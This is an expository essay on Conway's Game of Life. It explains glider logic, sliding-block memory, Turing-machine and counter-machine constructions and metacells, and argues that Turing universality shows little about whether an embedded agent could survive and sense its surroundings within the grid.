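# What the Turing universality of the Game of Life shows about embedded agents

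## The Game of Life, Turing machines and embedded agents

The Game of Life (Life for short) is a cellular automaton, an unbounded grid of square cells that are each live or dead. One fixed rule updates every cell simultaneously at each step. The Cambridge mathematician John Horton Conway devised Life, and the columnist Martin Gardner brought it to a wide public in *The Game of Life, Part I* (1970). A person chooses which cells start out live, and the rule determines everything afterwards.

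The Game of Life is relevant to the theory of agency because suitable patterns of cells can carry out any computation that a digital computer can. If a decision-making program is a computation, then it seems that a pattern in Life could run one. Such an agent would be made of the same kind of cells as its surroundings, governed by the same rule. How much Life's ability to support computation shows about such an agent is less obvious than it looks.

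### The rule and the common objects

Each cell has eight neighbours, four along its sides and four at its corners. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and any other live cell dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. All cells update at once, and each update is called a generation. Conway chose these numbers after long experiment because, as Gardner explains, he wanted patterns whose fate was hard to foresee. He wanted some patterns to appear to grow forever, but none that could easily be proved to do so, and he wanted some small patterns to change for a long time before settling.

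The blinker, named by Conway, is a row of three live cells on an otherwise dead grid that alternates between horizontal and vertical. When the row is horizontal, the middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. Twelve dead cells touch the row. The two directly above and below the middle cell have three live neighbours, so they come alive. The other ten stay dead, because the four above and below the end cells have two live neighbours and the six beyond the ends have one. The result is a vertical row of three, and by symmetry the next step restores the horizontal row.

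One extra live cell, present for a single generation, can permanently stop a blinker. If the cell is added to the end of the horizontal row, making four, the two inner cells survive, the outer two die, and four births leave a solid block two cells wide and three tall. In the next generation, the block becomes a ring of six cells called the beehive, which never changes again.

The beehive is a still life, a pattern that doesn't change. The most common still life is the block, a two-by-two square. The blinker is an oscillator, a pattern that returns to its starting state after a fixed number of generations. According to Esolang's *Game of Life*, a wiki page that lists the main results, Richard Guy found the glider in 1969. It has five cells and reappears every four generations one cell further along a diagonal. Since a cell responds only to its immediate neighbours, no influence can cross the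 grid faster than one cell per generation. Conway called this limit the speed of light, and the glider travels at a quarter of it. Gliders are the usual signal in Life because they keep their shape over any distance of empty grid.

Conway first guessed that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and he offered $50 for a proof or disproof. A group at MIT around William Gosper won the prize in November 1970 with a glider gun, an oscillator that emits a glider every 30 generations. The next year Gosper found the eater, a seven-cell still life that can absorb a glider, a blinker or one of several other objects and then recover its shape. Whether it recovers depends on how the object arrives, and a glider on the wrong path can destroy it.

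Most random starting patterns end in ash, a scatter of still lifes and oscillators. A typical example is the R pentomino, a five-cell pattern that runs for 1,103 generations, sends off six gliders and leaves eight blocks, four beehives, four blinkers, a ship, a boat and a loaf (the last three are small still lifes). Larger regions settle slowly. Robert Wainwright, who edited an early newsletter on Life, scattered 4,800 live cells over a 120 by 120 square. After 450 generations, the density had dropped from one third to one sixth and the pattern was still active.

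Wainwright also tried regular fields of still lifes. In one trial relevant to survival, he added one live cell to an infinite array of blocks. When the cell touched the corners of four blocks, the array removed it and recovered in two generations. At certain other positions, the added cell started a collapse that spread outwards at the speed of light, apparently without end. Testing only the first position would have wrongly suggested that the array repairs itself wherever a cell is added.

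### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

Alan Turing introduced his machines in 1936 to give an exact meaning to "mechanical procedure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines a machine as having a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At each step the machine reads one square, and its state and the symbol there determine what it writes in that square, which way it moves and which state it enters next. For example, a machine might have two rules: in state 1, write 0, move right and go to state 2; in state 2, write 1, move right and go to state 1. Started on a blank tape, it writes 0101 and so on forever. The definition allows unlimited tape and time, so some functions count as computable even though no computer made from the atoms of the universe could store the working. Turing also distinguished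 these automatic machines, which must get everything they need from the tape, from "choice machines", whose next step depends on a choice by an outside operator.

A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine. One part of its tape holds the other machine's rules in code, and another holds a running record of that machine's tape, state and head position. The universal machine finds the rule that applies to the latest record, writes the next record with the change that rule prescribes, and repeats. To simulate a different machine, it only needs different coded rules at the start, roughly as a laptop needs only a new program to do a different task.

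The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every *effective* method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and can be carried out by a person with pencil and paper, without any insight. The best evidence for the thesis is that every attempt to make this informal idea exact, including several very different from Turing's, has produced the same class of functions. Most logicians consider the thesis well supported but unproved, though Saul Kripke and a few others have argued that it can be proved.

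People often read more into the thesis than it contains. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that, by Turing's results, a standard computer with the right program and enough memory and time can display "any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever". The objection in the encyclopedia's entry is that the thesis covers only what a person could work out by rote, and a systematic pattern of responses might fall outside that. For an agent in Life there is a second difficulty, even if the pattern is computable. A function from inputs to outputs becomes a response to the environment only when something delivers the inputs and carries out the outputs.

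In 1971, Gardner reported that Gosper at MIT and Conway at Cambridge had independently shown how to simulate a Turing machine in Life, using gliders as pulses. Life is therefore called *Turing universal*, meaning that, given a suitable starting pattern, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Rendell later built a Turing machine in Life cell by cell, and other enthusiasts have made metapixels, large patterns that each behave as one cell of a simulated automaton. Such projects draw on a large stock of known parts, and Johnston and Greene (2022) describe in their textbook *Conway's Game of Life* how most recent patterns reuse older patterns and techniques.

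Conway described a Life pattern that would search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and fade away if it found one. Predicting whether that pattern lasts forever would therefore settle the theorem. (Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor have since proved it, so the pattern would last forever.) Because Life is Turing universal, a similar pattern can be built for any search a computer can make. It follows from Turing's results that no general method can tell, for every Life pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

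### Agent programs and embedded agents

An agent program, as the term will serve here, is a computable rule that takes the history of inputs and returns the next action:

$$a_k = \pi(o_1, o_2, \dots, o_{k-1})$$

Here $o_i$ is the $i$-th input, $a_k$ is the $k$-th action, and $\pi$ is a Turing-computable function. The list can omit past actions because $\pi$ and the earlier inputs determine them. A chess engine and a thermostat's controller both fit the definition.

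*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent, whose actions are also a function of its entire past interaction with the environment. (AIXI is uncomputable, so no Life pattern could run it, and the argument about Life does not cover it.) Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" and illustrate them with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and nothing that happens in the game can directly alter his brain.

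Their contrasting figure, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. On their account, an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as its environment. These features are connected. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain other copies of the agent, which makes it unclear which outputs are the agent's own.

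Demski and Garrabrant are mostly concerned with how Emmy should think, including how she can model a world too big to fit in her head and how she can evaluate an action when her choice is itself part of that world. Later work has kept this focus. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state exactly where AIXI fails as a model of embedded agency and to prove that the failures occur. They mainly study a variant that treats both the agent's actions and what it perceives as draws from a single universal probability distribution. These problems concern an agent that is already running. Life raises the earlier problem of whether the agent will still exist after a thousand generations.

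The formula for $\pi$ presupposes a fixed boundary between the workings of $\pi$ and its inputs. But Life's rule applies to every cell alike, and no cell is marked as belonging to either side, so any boundary is one the designer has chosen.

The existence of channels is another assumption. Suppose a Life computer reads a glider in a certain lane at a certain moment as a 1, and its absence as a 0. The same glider a few cells to the side may hit the computer's memory. Neither symbol represents that event, and $\pi$ has no value for it. The computer also can't detect the glider in advance, because cells affect only their neighbours and an approaching glider makes no difference to a pattern until the two touch. Sensing an object in Life is therefore the same kind of event as colliding with it, and whether the collision counts as information or damage depends on where it happens.

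An embedded agent also needs a body that lasts. The function $\pi$ is the same at every step, but the pattern that computes it may not survive. For example, a blinker might serve as the clock of a larger device that computes $\pi$. One stray live cell at the blinker's end would turn it into a beehive, which doesn't oscillate. The device would then have no clock, and nothing in the grid would compute $\pi$ any more.

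### Running somewhere and coping almost anywhere

The inference under examination is short. Life is Turing universal, and agent programs are computable. Therefore every agent program can run in Life.

If "run" means "compute", the conclusion follows. The easiest way to make it true is to build one large computer out of Life patterns and load it with both the agent program and a simulated world that supplies its inputs. The agent could be a chess engine, for example, and the world could include its opponent. The engine then plays in Life for as long as the computer works. But its situation is the same as Alexei's, because it interacts with a chessboard through perfect channels and never has to handle a Life cell, even though the board runs on gliders.

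An embedded agent in Life would have to do something else, and we can see the difference by comparing the two claims. $P$ is a pattern, and its surroundings $S$ are all the cells outside it.

| Existence claim | Robustness claim |
|---|---|
| There is a pattern and there are surroundings such that the program runs. | There is a pattern such that, for most surroundings, it survives, senses and acts. |
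| $\exists P\ \exists S:\ P$ runs the program in $S$ | $\exists P$ such that, for most $S$: $P$ survives, senses and acts in $S$ |

Turing universality supplies a pattern and suitable surroundings for every program. This gives no reason to think that any one pattern would work in most surroundings, although such a pattern might exist. Similarly, a locksmith who cuts a thousand different keys and makes a lock to fit each one shows that every one of those keys opens some lock, but gives no evidence that any key opens most of the locks in town.

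The usual constructions work in surroundings chosen to suit them. Esolang states Conway's theorem as the existence of a universal computer with *finitely many* live cells, so the grid is entirely dead beyond some distance. Random surroundings are hardly ever like that. If a coin toss decides each cell outside a 100 by 100 pattern, the chance that even the first ring of 404 cells is empty is $2^{-404}$, or about one in $10^{121}$, and a computer in Life needs far more room than 100 by 100. Ash would be easier to cope with, since most of its cells are dead. "Most surroundings" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify how the surroundings are generated, and a pattern might cope with ash but fail in a fresh random field. Requiring success in "all surroundings" would be too strict, at least for an agent with a goal, because the region outside could hold a second agent with the opposite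 goal, and they cannot both succeed.

Making the grid larger does not close the gap either. Conway thought it probable that in a large enough random Life space, after a long time, "intelligent self-reproducing animals will emerge and populate some parts", while Gardner preferred to call it possible. An infinite random grid contains, with probability one, every finite arrangement of cells, including a computer loaded with any agent program and surrounded by a dead border of any finite width. Influence travels at most one cell per generation, so a border $T$ cells wide, lying outside all the space the machine uses, gives it at least $T$ generations undisturbed. This is the existence claim again, with the machine arising by chance instead of design. Once outside influence crosses the border, the machine has to deal with it.

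## Computers built in Life and what they prove

People have shown that Life is universal by designing machines in it and, since 2000, building them in full. These machines are ordinary Life patterns that anyone can load into a simulator and run. Their parts are simple enough to follow by hand, and doing so is the easiest way to see how much of the grid the designer has to control.

### Gates from colliding gliders

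A Gosper gun emits one glider every 30 generations, forming an evenly spaced line that moves along a diagonal. Removing some of the gliders lets the line carry a message, with a glider standing for 1 and a gap for 0. The signal crosses dead cells without a wire, and it arrives intact only if nothing gets in its way.

Two gliders that meet at right angles with the right timing destroy each other, which is enough to build a NOT gate. The designer aims a full stream of gliders from a gun across the incoming message. Each glider in the message destroys one of the gun's gliders, and the gun's other gliders pass through the gaps, so the stream past the crossing has gliders exactly where the message had gaps.

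*Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life* (Rendell, 2014) lists the parts that Conway used. AND and OR take two messages, A and B, and both gates start with the gun's stream crossing A and then B. A glider in B gets through only if A has already removed the gun's glider, so what remains of B is "A AND B". The gun's glider gets through only if A and B are both empty, so inverting what remains of the gun's stream gives "A OR B".

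| A | B | Gun's glider after crossing A | What remains of B (AND) | Gun's glider after crossing both | Inverted (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | present | 0 | present | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | present | 0 | absent | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | absent | 0 | absent | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | absent | 1 | absent | 1 |

The timing has to be exact. Two gliders that meet at right angles in a slightly different alignment can produce the *kickback reaction*, in which one glider disappears and the other goes back the way it came. Another alignment leaves a block. So a badly timed glider can give a wrong bit or, worse, leave an object in the lane for later gliders to hit.

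Two full streams from Gosper guns can't cross without colliding, which is a problem for any circuit with more than a few gates. Conway used the kickback reaction to thin the streams, since streams with a glider every 60 generations can pass through each other. The much later machine in *Building a computer in Conway's game of life* uses the same 60-generation spacing for the same reason. Copying a signal is also difficult, because a gate uses up its inputs. Conway put data in only one slot out of ten and used the other slots to make the copies.

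Gates like these can do arithmetic. In the mid-1980s David Buckingham and Mark Niemiec built an adder that takes in two binary numbers as glider streams, lowest digit first. In Rendell's example the inputs are 0111 (14) and 1100 (3), and 900 generations later the output is 10001 (17). The glider that carries a 1 to the next digit turns into an eater, and a later collision turns it back into a glider. This delays the carry by 60 generations, just long enough for it to meet the next digit.

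### A number stored as a distance

A universal computer needs unlimited storage, but a fixed set of gates can hold only a fixed amount of data. Conway got unlimited storage from a single block by representing a number as the block's diagonal distance from a home position. The computer changes the number by firing gliders that move the block. According to Life Lexicon's *Sliding block memory*, Conway used two gliders to pull the block in by three diagonal cells and thirty to push it back out. In 1990 Dean Hickerson found a version that moves the block one cell at a time and needs far fewer gliders, two to pull and three to push.

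The computer also needs a way to detect when the number is zero. Hickerson's pattern sends an extra glider across the block's path during each subtraction. If the subtraction brings the block to zero, the reaction deletes the extra glider. Otherwise, the glider reaches the far side, which indicates that the number is not yet zero.

The stored number has no upper limit because the grid has no edge. But the block is exposed, and the diagonal between it and the computer has to stay clear however far out the block goes.

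### Conway's proof

A *counter machine* is a computer whose only storage is a few such numbers. Its instructions are minimal. INC adds one to a counter. DEC subtracts one, unless the counter is already zero, in which case the machine jumps to a different instruction. HLT stops. This program adds counter $c_1$ to counter $c_2$:

- 01: DEC $c_1$, then go to 02 (if $c_1$ is zero, go to 03)
- 02: INC $c_2$, then go to 01
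- 03: HLT

Starting from $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 3$, it runs as follows.

| Instruction | What happens | $c_1$ | $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | $c_1$ is not zero, so subtract one | 1 | 3 |
| 02 | add one to $c_2$ | 1 | 4 |
| 01 | $c_1$ is not zero, so subtract one | 0 | 4 |
| 02 | add one to $c_2$ | 0 | 5 |
| 01 | $c_1$ is zero, so jump to 03 | 0 | 5 |
| 03 | stop | 0 | 5 |

Marvin Minsky showed that a counter machine can simulate any Turing machine, although it looks far too weak to do so. The simulation stores the tape on each side of the head as a binary number, with the lowest digit nearest the head. Suppose the tape reads 1 0 1 **1** 0 1 1, with the head on the bold square. The left side is the number 5. The right side, read outwards from the head, has the digits 0, 1, 1 from lowest to highest, which makes 6. If the machine now writes 0 and moves right, the left number doubles and gains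 the written digit, giving 10. The right number halves to 3, and the remainder, 0, is the symbol now under the head. Counters can double and halve with loops like the one above (a doubling loop subtracts one from one counter and adds two to another until the first is empty). However, the numbers grow exponentially with the length of tape in use.

Conway's proof appeared in 1982 in *Winning Ways*, a book on mathematical games by Elwyn Berlekamp, Conway and Richard Guy. In the proof, a finite circuit of glider gates holds the program and selects the next instruction, and sliding blocks serve as the counters. Life can therefore run any counter machine, and so any Turing machine.

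This proof may not have been complete. Wolfram Science's *Some Historical Notes* reports that Conway worked on an explicit proof based on this kind of machine but apparently never finished it, although by the 1980s the result was generally believed. This matters less now, because Paul Chapman built such a machine in 2002. In his pattern, each instruction has its own row. To carry out an instruction, a spaceship (a moving pattern like the glider, but travelling along rows or columns) flies along that row, and a splitter copies it. The original goes on to the counter. For a DEC instruction, the copy goes back to arm two latches, one for each possible next instruction. A return signal from the counter then triggers one latch and resets the other.

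Chapman's machine is universal, with 12 counters and 87 instructions that simulate any other counter machine. It stores the simulated program and its data as products of primes. For example, two counters that both hold 1 become $2^1 \times 3^1 = 6$, and the machine recovers the entries by repeated division. This encoding makes it extremely slow. The adding program above needs four instructions to work out 1 + 1, and Chapman's machine needs 1,560 of its own to simulate them, which takes about 32.5 million generations.

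### Rendell's Turing machines

Rendell wanted a proof that more people could follow, so he built a Turing machine directly, with a tape whose symbols a viewer can pick out on the screen. The version he finished in 2000 has three states and three symbols. Its program is an array of nine memory cells, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each memory cell is a loop 240 generations long with room for eight gliders, which encode the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. To read a memory cell, the machine sends one spaceship along the row for the current state and another up the column for the current symbol. They collide at the right cell and open it, and its contents come out as a string of gliders.

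The tape consists of two stacks, one for each side of the head. Each stack cell stores a symbol as up to three gliders, trapped between two glider streams that repeatedly turn them back. When the head moves, one stack gains a symbol and the other loses one, so the tape in effect slides past a stationary machine. Rendell's demonstration program turns a string of two 1s into a string of four.

Rendell's 2010 machine uses the same design with a bigger program. It is a universal Turing machine with 13 states and 8 symbols. Its tape is still only as long as Rendell made it, which is enough for a demonstration but not for universality. He could have specified an endless row of empty stack cells in each direction, but then the starting pattern would have been infinite.

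The 2011 version solves this by building its own tape. Two convoys of *rakes* (moving patterns that drop gliders at regular intervals) travel outwards on either side of each stack. Rendell's *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes how gliders from the two convoys collide at the end of the stack and assemble a new stack cell. The gliders make a field of still lifes, then set the moving parts going, and then connect the new cell to the stack. The stack grows at an eighth of the speed of light, or about one new cell every 720 generations. The machine takes 23,040 generations per step and uses at most one new cell per step, so it never runs out of cells.

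| Machine | Size at the start (cells) | Demonstration | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine, 2000 | 1,700 × 1,600 | doubles a string of two symbols | 165,600 |
| Universal counter machine, 2002 | 3,800 × 18,860 | simulates 1 + 1 | 32.5 million |
| Universal Turing machine, 2010 | 12,690 × 12,652 | simulates the doubling of three symbols | 116 million |
| The same with growing tape, 2011 | about 100,000 × 100,000 | the same | 141 million |

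LifeWiki's *Universal computer* credits the 2011 version of Rendell's machine with removing the need for a starting pattern of unbounded size. Chapman's counter machine had already managed with a finite pattern, since pushing a block further out needs no new structure. Rendell's achievement was to do it with a readable tape. This matters for embedded agents because a finite pattern on an otherwise dead grid is at least the kind of thing that could sit somewhere in a larger world, unlike a machine with two infinite arms.

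The pattern keeps growing even after the machine has enough tape, because the rakes don't stop. The fastest travel at half the speed of light. Rendell's run started with 692,000 live cells and ended with about 971 million, roughly two thirds of them in gliders. By then the pattern was some 141 million cells across, and the machine had only doubled a string of three symbols. Every cell the pattern grew into had to be dead when the convoys arrived.

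Running any program in Life is now close to practical. With the HashLife algorithm, which stores how a region develops and reuses the result wherever the region recurs, Rendell's laptop ran those 141 million generations in 69 seconds. *A Simple CPU on the Game of Life* (Carlini, 2021) presents a register machine in Life that factors 15 in a few minutes, and LifeWiki lists a 32-bit processor from December 2024 with 15 registers and working memory. A Stanford University web page (2001), written before most of this work, was too pessimistic in describing a Life computer as too complicated for anything but the simplest calculations.

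### When a pattern counts as computing

Nobody looking at Rendell's machine doubts that it computes. A general definition is harder to find, and one review of the field, by Ollinger, declined to offer any because none of the existing proposals was convincing. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, set out to fill the gap. Let $c$ be a configuration of a Turing machine, meaning its tape, state and head position, and let $T$ be one step of the machine. Let $F$ be one generation of the cellular automaton. The automaton simulates the machine if there are an encoder $E$, a decoder $D$ and a delay $\tau$ such that

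$$D\big((F^{\tau})^{n}(E(c))\big) = T^{n}(c) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and every } n.$$

The encoder translates the machine's configuration into a starting pattern, the automaton runs for the time that $n$ machine steps take, and the decoder translates the resulting pattern back. The result must be the configuration the machine would have reached after $n$ steps. The delay $\tau$ is the number of generations per machine step, and it may vary from step to step. The full definition also lets the pattern drift across the grid. For Rendell's machine from 2000, $\tau$ is 11,040. The starting pattern encodes the machine with two 1s on its tape, and after 15 steps, or 165,600 generations, the decoded tape has four 1s.

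The equation alone is too easy to satisfy. Cotler and colleagues describe an automaton that leaves its input untouched and adds one mark to a tally at each step. The decoder reads the input, counts the marks, runs the Turing machine for that many steps and reports the result. The equation holds for every $n$, so this automaton would count as universal, although it only counts steps. In their other example, the automaton only shifts everything one cell to the left. The encoder works out the Turing machine's entire future and writes the successive configurations in a row, and the decoder reads whichever one has reached the origin. In both examples, the encoder or decoder does all the computing.

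The remedy is to require that the encoder and decoder be simpler than the computation that people attribute to the automaton. Formally, the encoder, the decoder and the calculation of the delay must all finish within a time limit that is some computable function of the size of the machine's configuration. This excludes both examples, even if the limit is astronomically large. A universal Turing machine can run for longer, on a short input and in a small space, than any fixed limit of this sort allows, so a decoder that redoes the whole computation will sometimes exceed the limit.

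Cotler and colleagues call an automaton *locally universal* if it can simulate a universal Turing machine in this way, within a region that grows with the amount of tape in use. They check the definition in detail for Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton whose universality proof is notoriously intricate, and show that its encoder and decoder can run in polynomial time. They also count Life as locally universal. Rendell's 2011 machine seems a much easier case than Rule 110, since its encoder only has to place known parts at known positions on a grid of dead cells.

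The surroundings appear only once in the equation, and this is the feature that matters for an agent. The encoder sets them when it sets up the machine, using one of a finite list of permitted backgrounds. After that, $F$ alone determines what happens. The equation has no term for something that arrives at generation 5,000 from a part of the grid that the encoder did not set. An automaton can therefore be locally universal even if a single unplanned glider would make every one of its computers fail.

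### What the constructions take for granted

The proofs assume that the designer sets every cell exactly, that the update rule never makes an error, that the surroundings are free of debris and that all the input is in place before the start. These assumptions are legitimate for showing that some pattern computes, but each one limits what the proofs show about a pattern that has to live in Life.

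Exact placement matters because a computer made of gliders has little tolerance for timing errors. Chapman later built a version of his machine from still lifes, in which a slow signal sweeps down the column of latches while faster gliders arm the latches further down. If a glider overtakes the signal, the signal also sets off the newly armed instruction, so two instructions run at once. Rendell notes that the extra triggers soon multiply exponentially. The fix was to insert an instruction that does nothing, so that the arming glider arrives later. The wrong program layout is enough to cause this fault, even in a perfect machine with nothing else on the grid.

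Cells in Life update without error by definition. Any physical device implementing the grid would have to be engineered to do the same, and computing with cells that sometimes fail is a separate and much harder problem.

The longer these machines compute, the more empty grid they need, because their parts don't stay in one place. Chapman's blocks slide outwards as the stored numbers grow, and Rendell's convoys never stop moving. Sealing off the region where a machine starts is therefore not enough.

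The condition on inputs goes back to Turing's automatic machines, which have no input except their tape. Rendell's pattern comes close to an exception. To make the tape easier to change, he stored its initial contents outside the later machines as a long line of gliders, which fly in and fill the stacks. Three extra eaters hold up the computation until the last gliders in the line delete them. So a computer in Life can take in gliders from elsewhere on the grid, but Rendell placed these gliders before generation 0, in the one lane and at the one spacing that the loader accepts.

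### An agent in a sealed world

Suppose someone wants to build an agent in Life using a counter machine. The simplest grid-world is a corridor one square wide, with an agent in it and some food to the east. Three counters are enough to represent it. Counter $e$ holds the number of squares between the agent and the food, $o$ holds the agent's latest observation (1 for "food ahead", 0 for "food here") and $a$ holds its action (1 for "step east"). The agent program $\pi$ makes the agent step east if the observation is 1 and stop if it is 0.

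| Label | Instruction | Belongs to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | DEC $e$, go to 02 (if zero, 04) | world | check whether the food is further on |
| 02 | INC $e$, go to 03 | world | restore the distance after the check |
| 03 | INC $o$, go to 04 | world | deliver the observation "food ahead" |
| 04 | DEC $o$, go to 05 (if zero, 08) | agent | read the observation |
| 05 | INC $a$, go to 06 | agent | choose "step east" |
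| 06 | DEC $a$, go to 07 (if zero, 01) | world | collect the action |
| 07 | DEC $e$, go to 01 (if zero, 01) | world | move the agent one square |
| 08 | HLT | agent | stop at the food |

If the food is two squares away, seven instructions take the agent one square east and seven more take it to the food. Then $e$ is zero, so instruction 01 skips the observation. At instruction 04 $o$ is zero, and the machine halts. The agent has sensed, acted and reached its goal in 17 instructions. A second distance counter would give it a two-dimensional world. With one of the larger processors, the world could include weather and other agents, and $\pi$ could be any computable program.

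In the Life pattern, $o$ is a block. "Seeing food" is three gliders pushing that block out by one diagonal cell, and reading the observation is two gliders pulling it back. A step east is the block for $e$ moving one cell nearer home. No live cell is the food, and the corridor exists only as the position of a block and the instructions that treat that position as a distance.

The agent would receive the same observations in the same order, and take the same steps, whether the grid outside the computer was empty or contained a real Life block a hundred cells from the computer's edge, well away from any lane that the gliders use. The agent can't detect the real block, and nothing that $\pi$ could return would move it. This would still be true if $\pi$ were far more intelligent, because instructions 01 to 03 compute the observation from $e$ alone.

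The surroundings can still affect the agent, but only by breaking something. *Paul Rendell* (Sipper, 2017), a review of the book based on Rendell's thesis, illustrates a glider hitting a block so that both vanish. The test for zero relies on a subtraction deleting a glider when the block reaches home. If a stray glider destroyed the block that stores $e$, no block could reach home, so the machine would presumably keep outputting "food ahead" at every step and the agent would walk east forever.

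To open the machine to its surroundings, someone would have to make instruction 03 depend on the grid outside. This would require a part that collides with an object such as a block or a passing glider, survives the collision, and converts the object into gliders with the exact spacing that moves the block for $o$. Rendell's loader does this conversion for gliders that are already in the right lane. None of the machines described here has a part that does it for ash.

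## Patterns that simulate the Game of Life inside itself

The corridor agent's world consists of three numbers. A Life computer could simulate a richer world, even a region of Life itself, but it would have to update the region one cell at a time and could never finish one generation of an infinite grid. Life enthusiasts have avoided this limit by designing large patterns, called metacells, that each behave like one cell of a simulated automaton. If metacells cover the whole grid, they all update together and simulate an entire grid on top of the real one. An agent in the simulated grid would have surroundings that obey Life's own rule and can contain gliders, ash and anything else that occurs in Life.

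### Simulating a whole automaton

A cellular automaton is *intrinsically universal* if it can simulate every other automaton of its dimension, cell by cell. Durand and Róka (1998), in *The Game of Life*, give a precise definition. Let $A$ be the simulated automaton and $B$ the one that simulates it, and let $c$ be a configuration of $A$, meaning a state for every cell of its infinite grid. Then $B$ simulates $A$ if there are a one-to-one encoding $f$ and a fixed number $T$ such that

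$$f(A(c)) = B^{T}(f(c)) \quad \text{for every } c.$$

Running $A$ for one step and then encoding the result gives the same grid as encoding first and then running $B$ for $T$ steps, so simulating $n$ steps of $A$ takes $nT$ steps of $B$. The encoding $f$ must also work locally and in the same way across the whole grid. This prevents $f$ from computing future steps in advance and storing them, which is how one of the sham computers in the previous section worked.

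Intrinsic universality is a stronger property than Turing universality. A Turing machine starts from a finite input and changes one square at a time. Durand-Lose (2007) points out in *Cellular Automata, Universality of* that an infinite grid has uncountably many configurations, so finite inputs can't represent them all, and that an automaton updates every cell at every step. An intrinsically universal automaton is also Turing universal, because it can simulate an automaton that contains a universal computer. But a Turing-universal automaton isn't always intrinsically universal. Cotler and colleagues give the example of certain reversible automata, which can run a universal computer but can't simulate an automaton that loses information as it runs.

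Whether an automaton is intrinsically universal depends on the definition of simulation, and Durand-Lose's survey lists several. No automaton is intrinsically universal under Mazoyer and Rapaport's strict definition, while an automaton that only shifts its cells one place to the left can simulate everything under the loosest of Hertling's definitions. Durand and Róka's definition avoids both extremes.

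### Durand and Róka's proof

Durand and Róka proved that Life is intrinsically universal, using the glider gates described earlier. Each state of any two-dimensional automaton can be written as a string of bits, so the automaton's update rule is a Boolean function from the bits of a cell and its neighbours to the bits of the cell's next state. Glider gates can compute any Boolean function, so a circuit of them can compute this update rule. The construction replaces each cell of the automaton with a large square of Life cells containing a copy of the circuit, and connects each circuit's output to the inputs of the circuits around it.

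The hard part is timing, because signals from all the neighbours have to arrive together and some have further to travel than others. Detours can delay the early signals, but they need room. Durand and Róka solve this by enlarging the whole layout. If every length grows by a factor of $M$, the delays that the circuit needs also grow by a factor of $M$, while the room for detours grows by a factor of $M^2$. The detours must therefore fit at some size, although the proof doesn't give that size.

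Durand and Róka also believed they had found an error in Conway's proof of Turing universality. Conway's glider guns fire so often that a circuit puts out stray signals between the meaningful ones, and those stray signals could alter the stored numbers. Guns that fire less often would help, but in Conway's design they are also larger, which makes the circuit longer, so it needs guns that fire even less often. Simulating a whole automaton avoids the problem because it needs no separately stored numbers.

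### The metacells that people have built

David Bell had already built a metacell for Life in 1996. According to LifeWiki's *Unit cell*, it uses standard glider logic, and its on and off states differ by a single glider. In 2004 Jared Prince modified Bell's design to make the *deep cell*, which can run two or more separate Life grids in the same metacells. Two agents in separate grids could therefore share every metacell without being able to detect or affect each other.

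Brice Due completed the OTCA metapixel in 2006. Its on and off states look different when a viewer zooms out, so an array of metapixels looks like an ordinary Life pattern. It can also run any *Life-like* rule, in which a cell's next state depends only on its current state and its number of live neighbours.

Adam Goucher's *p1 megacell* of 2008 removes that restriction. It can distinguish a live neighbour to the north from one to the south, so it can run all $2^{512}$ two-state rules that use the eight surrounding cells. According to LifeWiki's *p1 megacell*, the mechanism again represents a number as the position of a block. The megacell stores nine bits, one for each neighbour and one for itself, as the presence or absence of a boat. A boat at position $N$ (from 0 to 8) releases $2^N$ gliders, each of which sets off a reaction that pulls the block 12 cells along a row of 512 slots. For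 example, if the megacell is on and its only live neighbour is to the east, position 8 releases 256 gliders and position 0 releases one, so the block moves 257 slots. A final glider tests that slot, and the megacell comes on if the slot contains an eater. One simulated step takes 16,777,216 generations, compared with 35,328 for the metapixel.

### One cycle of the OTCA metapixel

A metapixel is a square 2,048 cells wide. Amanda Ghassaei worked out how it operates mostly by running it in the simulator Golly, and she describes each stage in a blog post.

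A clock controls the metapixel's timing. In it, a stream of spaceships repeatedly hits a block, and each hit pulls the block eight cells nearer and releases a glider. A fence of eaters absorbs nearly all of these gliders, but seven pass through gaps, so each enters the rest of the metapixel at a fixed point in the cycle.

Eight beehives, one for each neighbour, record whether the neighbours are on or off. When a neighbour is on, a spaceship runs round its border and causes a glider to hit that neighbour's beehive, which becomes a block and a pond (another small still life). When the neighbour is off, no glider comes and the beehive stays as it is. The Life Lexicon entry *Honey bit* describes these two arrangements as a memory unit that stores 0 or 1.

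To count the live neighbours, the first three clock gliders release nine lightweight spaceships, which travel clockwise round the metapixel in single file. Whenever the train reaches a pond, the leading ship hits it and both disappear, leaving a beehive for the next cycle. With $n$ live neighbours, $9 - n$ ships return.

The returning train collides with an oncoming spaceship at a point that depends on how many ships are missing from the front of the train, so the collision point encodes the count. The collision sends out two gliders, one towards a column for the birth rule and one towards a column for the survival rule. Each column has nine slots, for counts from 0 to 8, and an eater in a slot means that birth or survival occurs at that count. For Life's rule, the birth column has an eater in slot 3, and the survival column has eaters in slots 2 and 3.

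Two more spaceships then read the results, and a set of one-use reflectors combines them with the metapixel's present state. Let $C$ be 1 if the metapixel is on, $B$ be 1 if the birth condition holds, and $S$ be 1 if the survival condition holds. The metapixel switches state exactly when

$$(C \text{ and not } S) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } C).$$

A simulated blinker, lying horizontally, shows all four possible outcomes.

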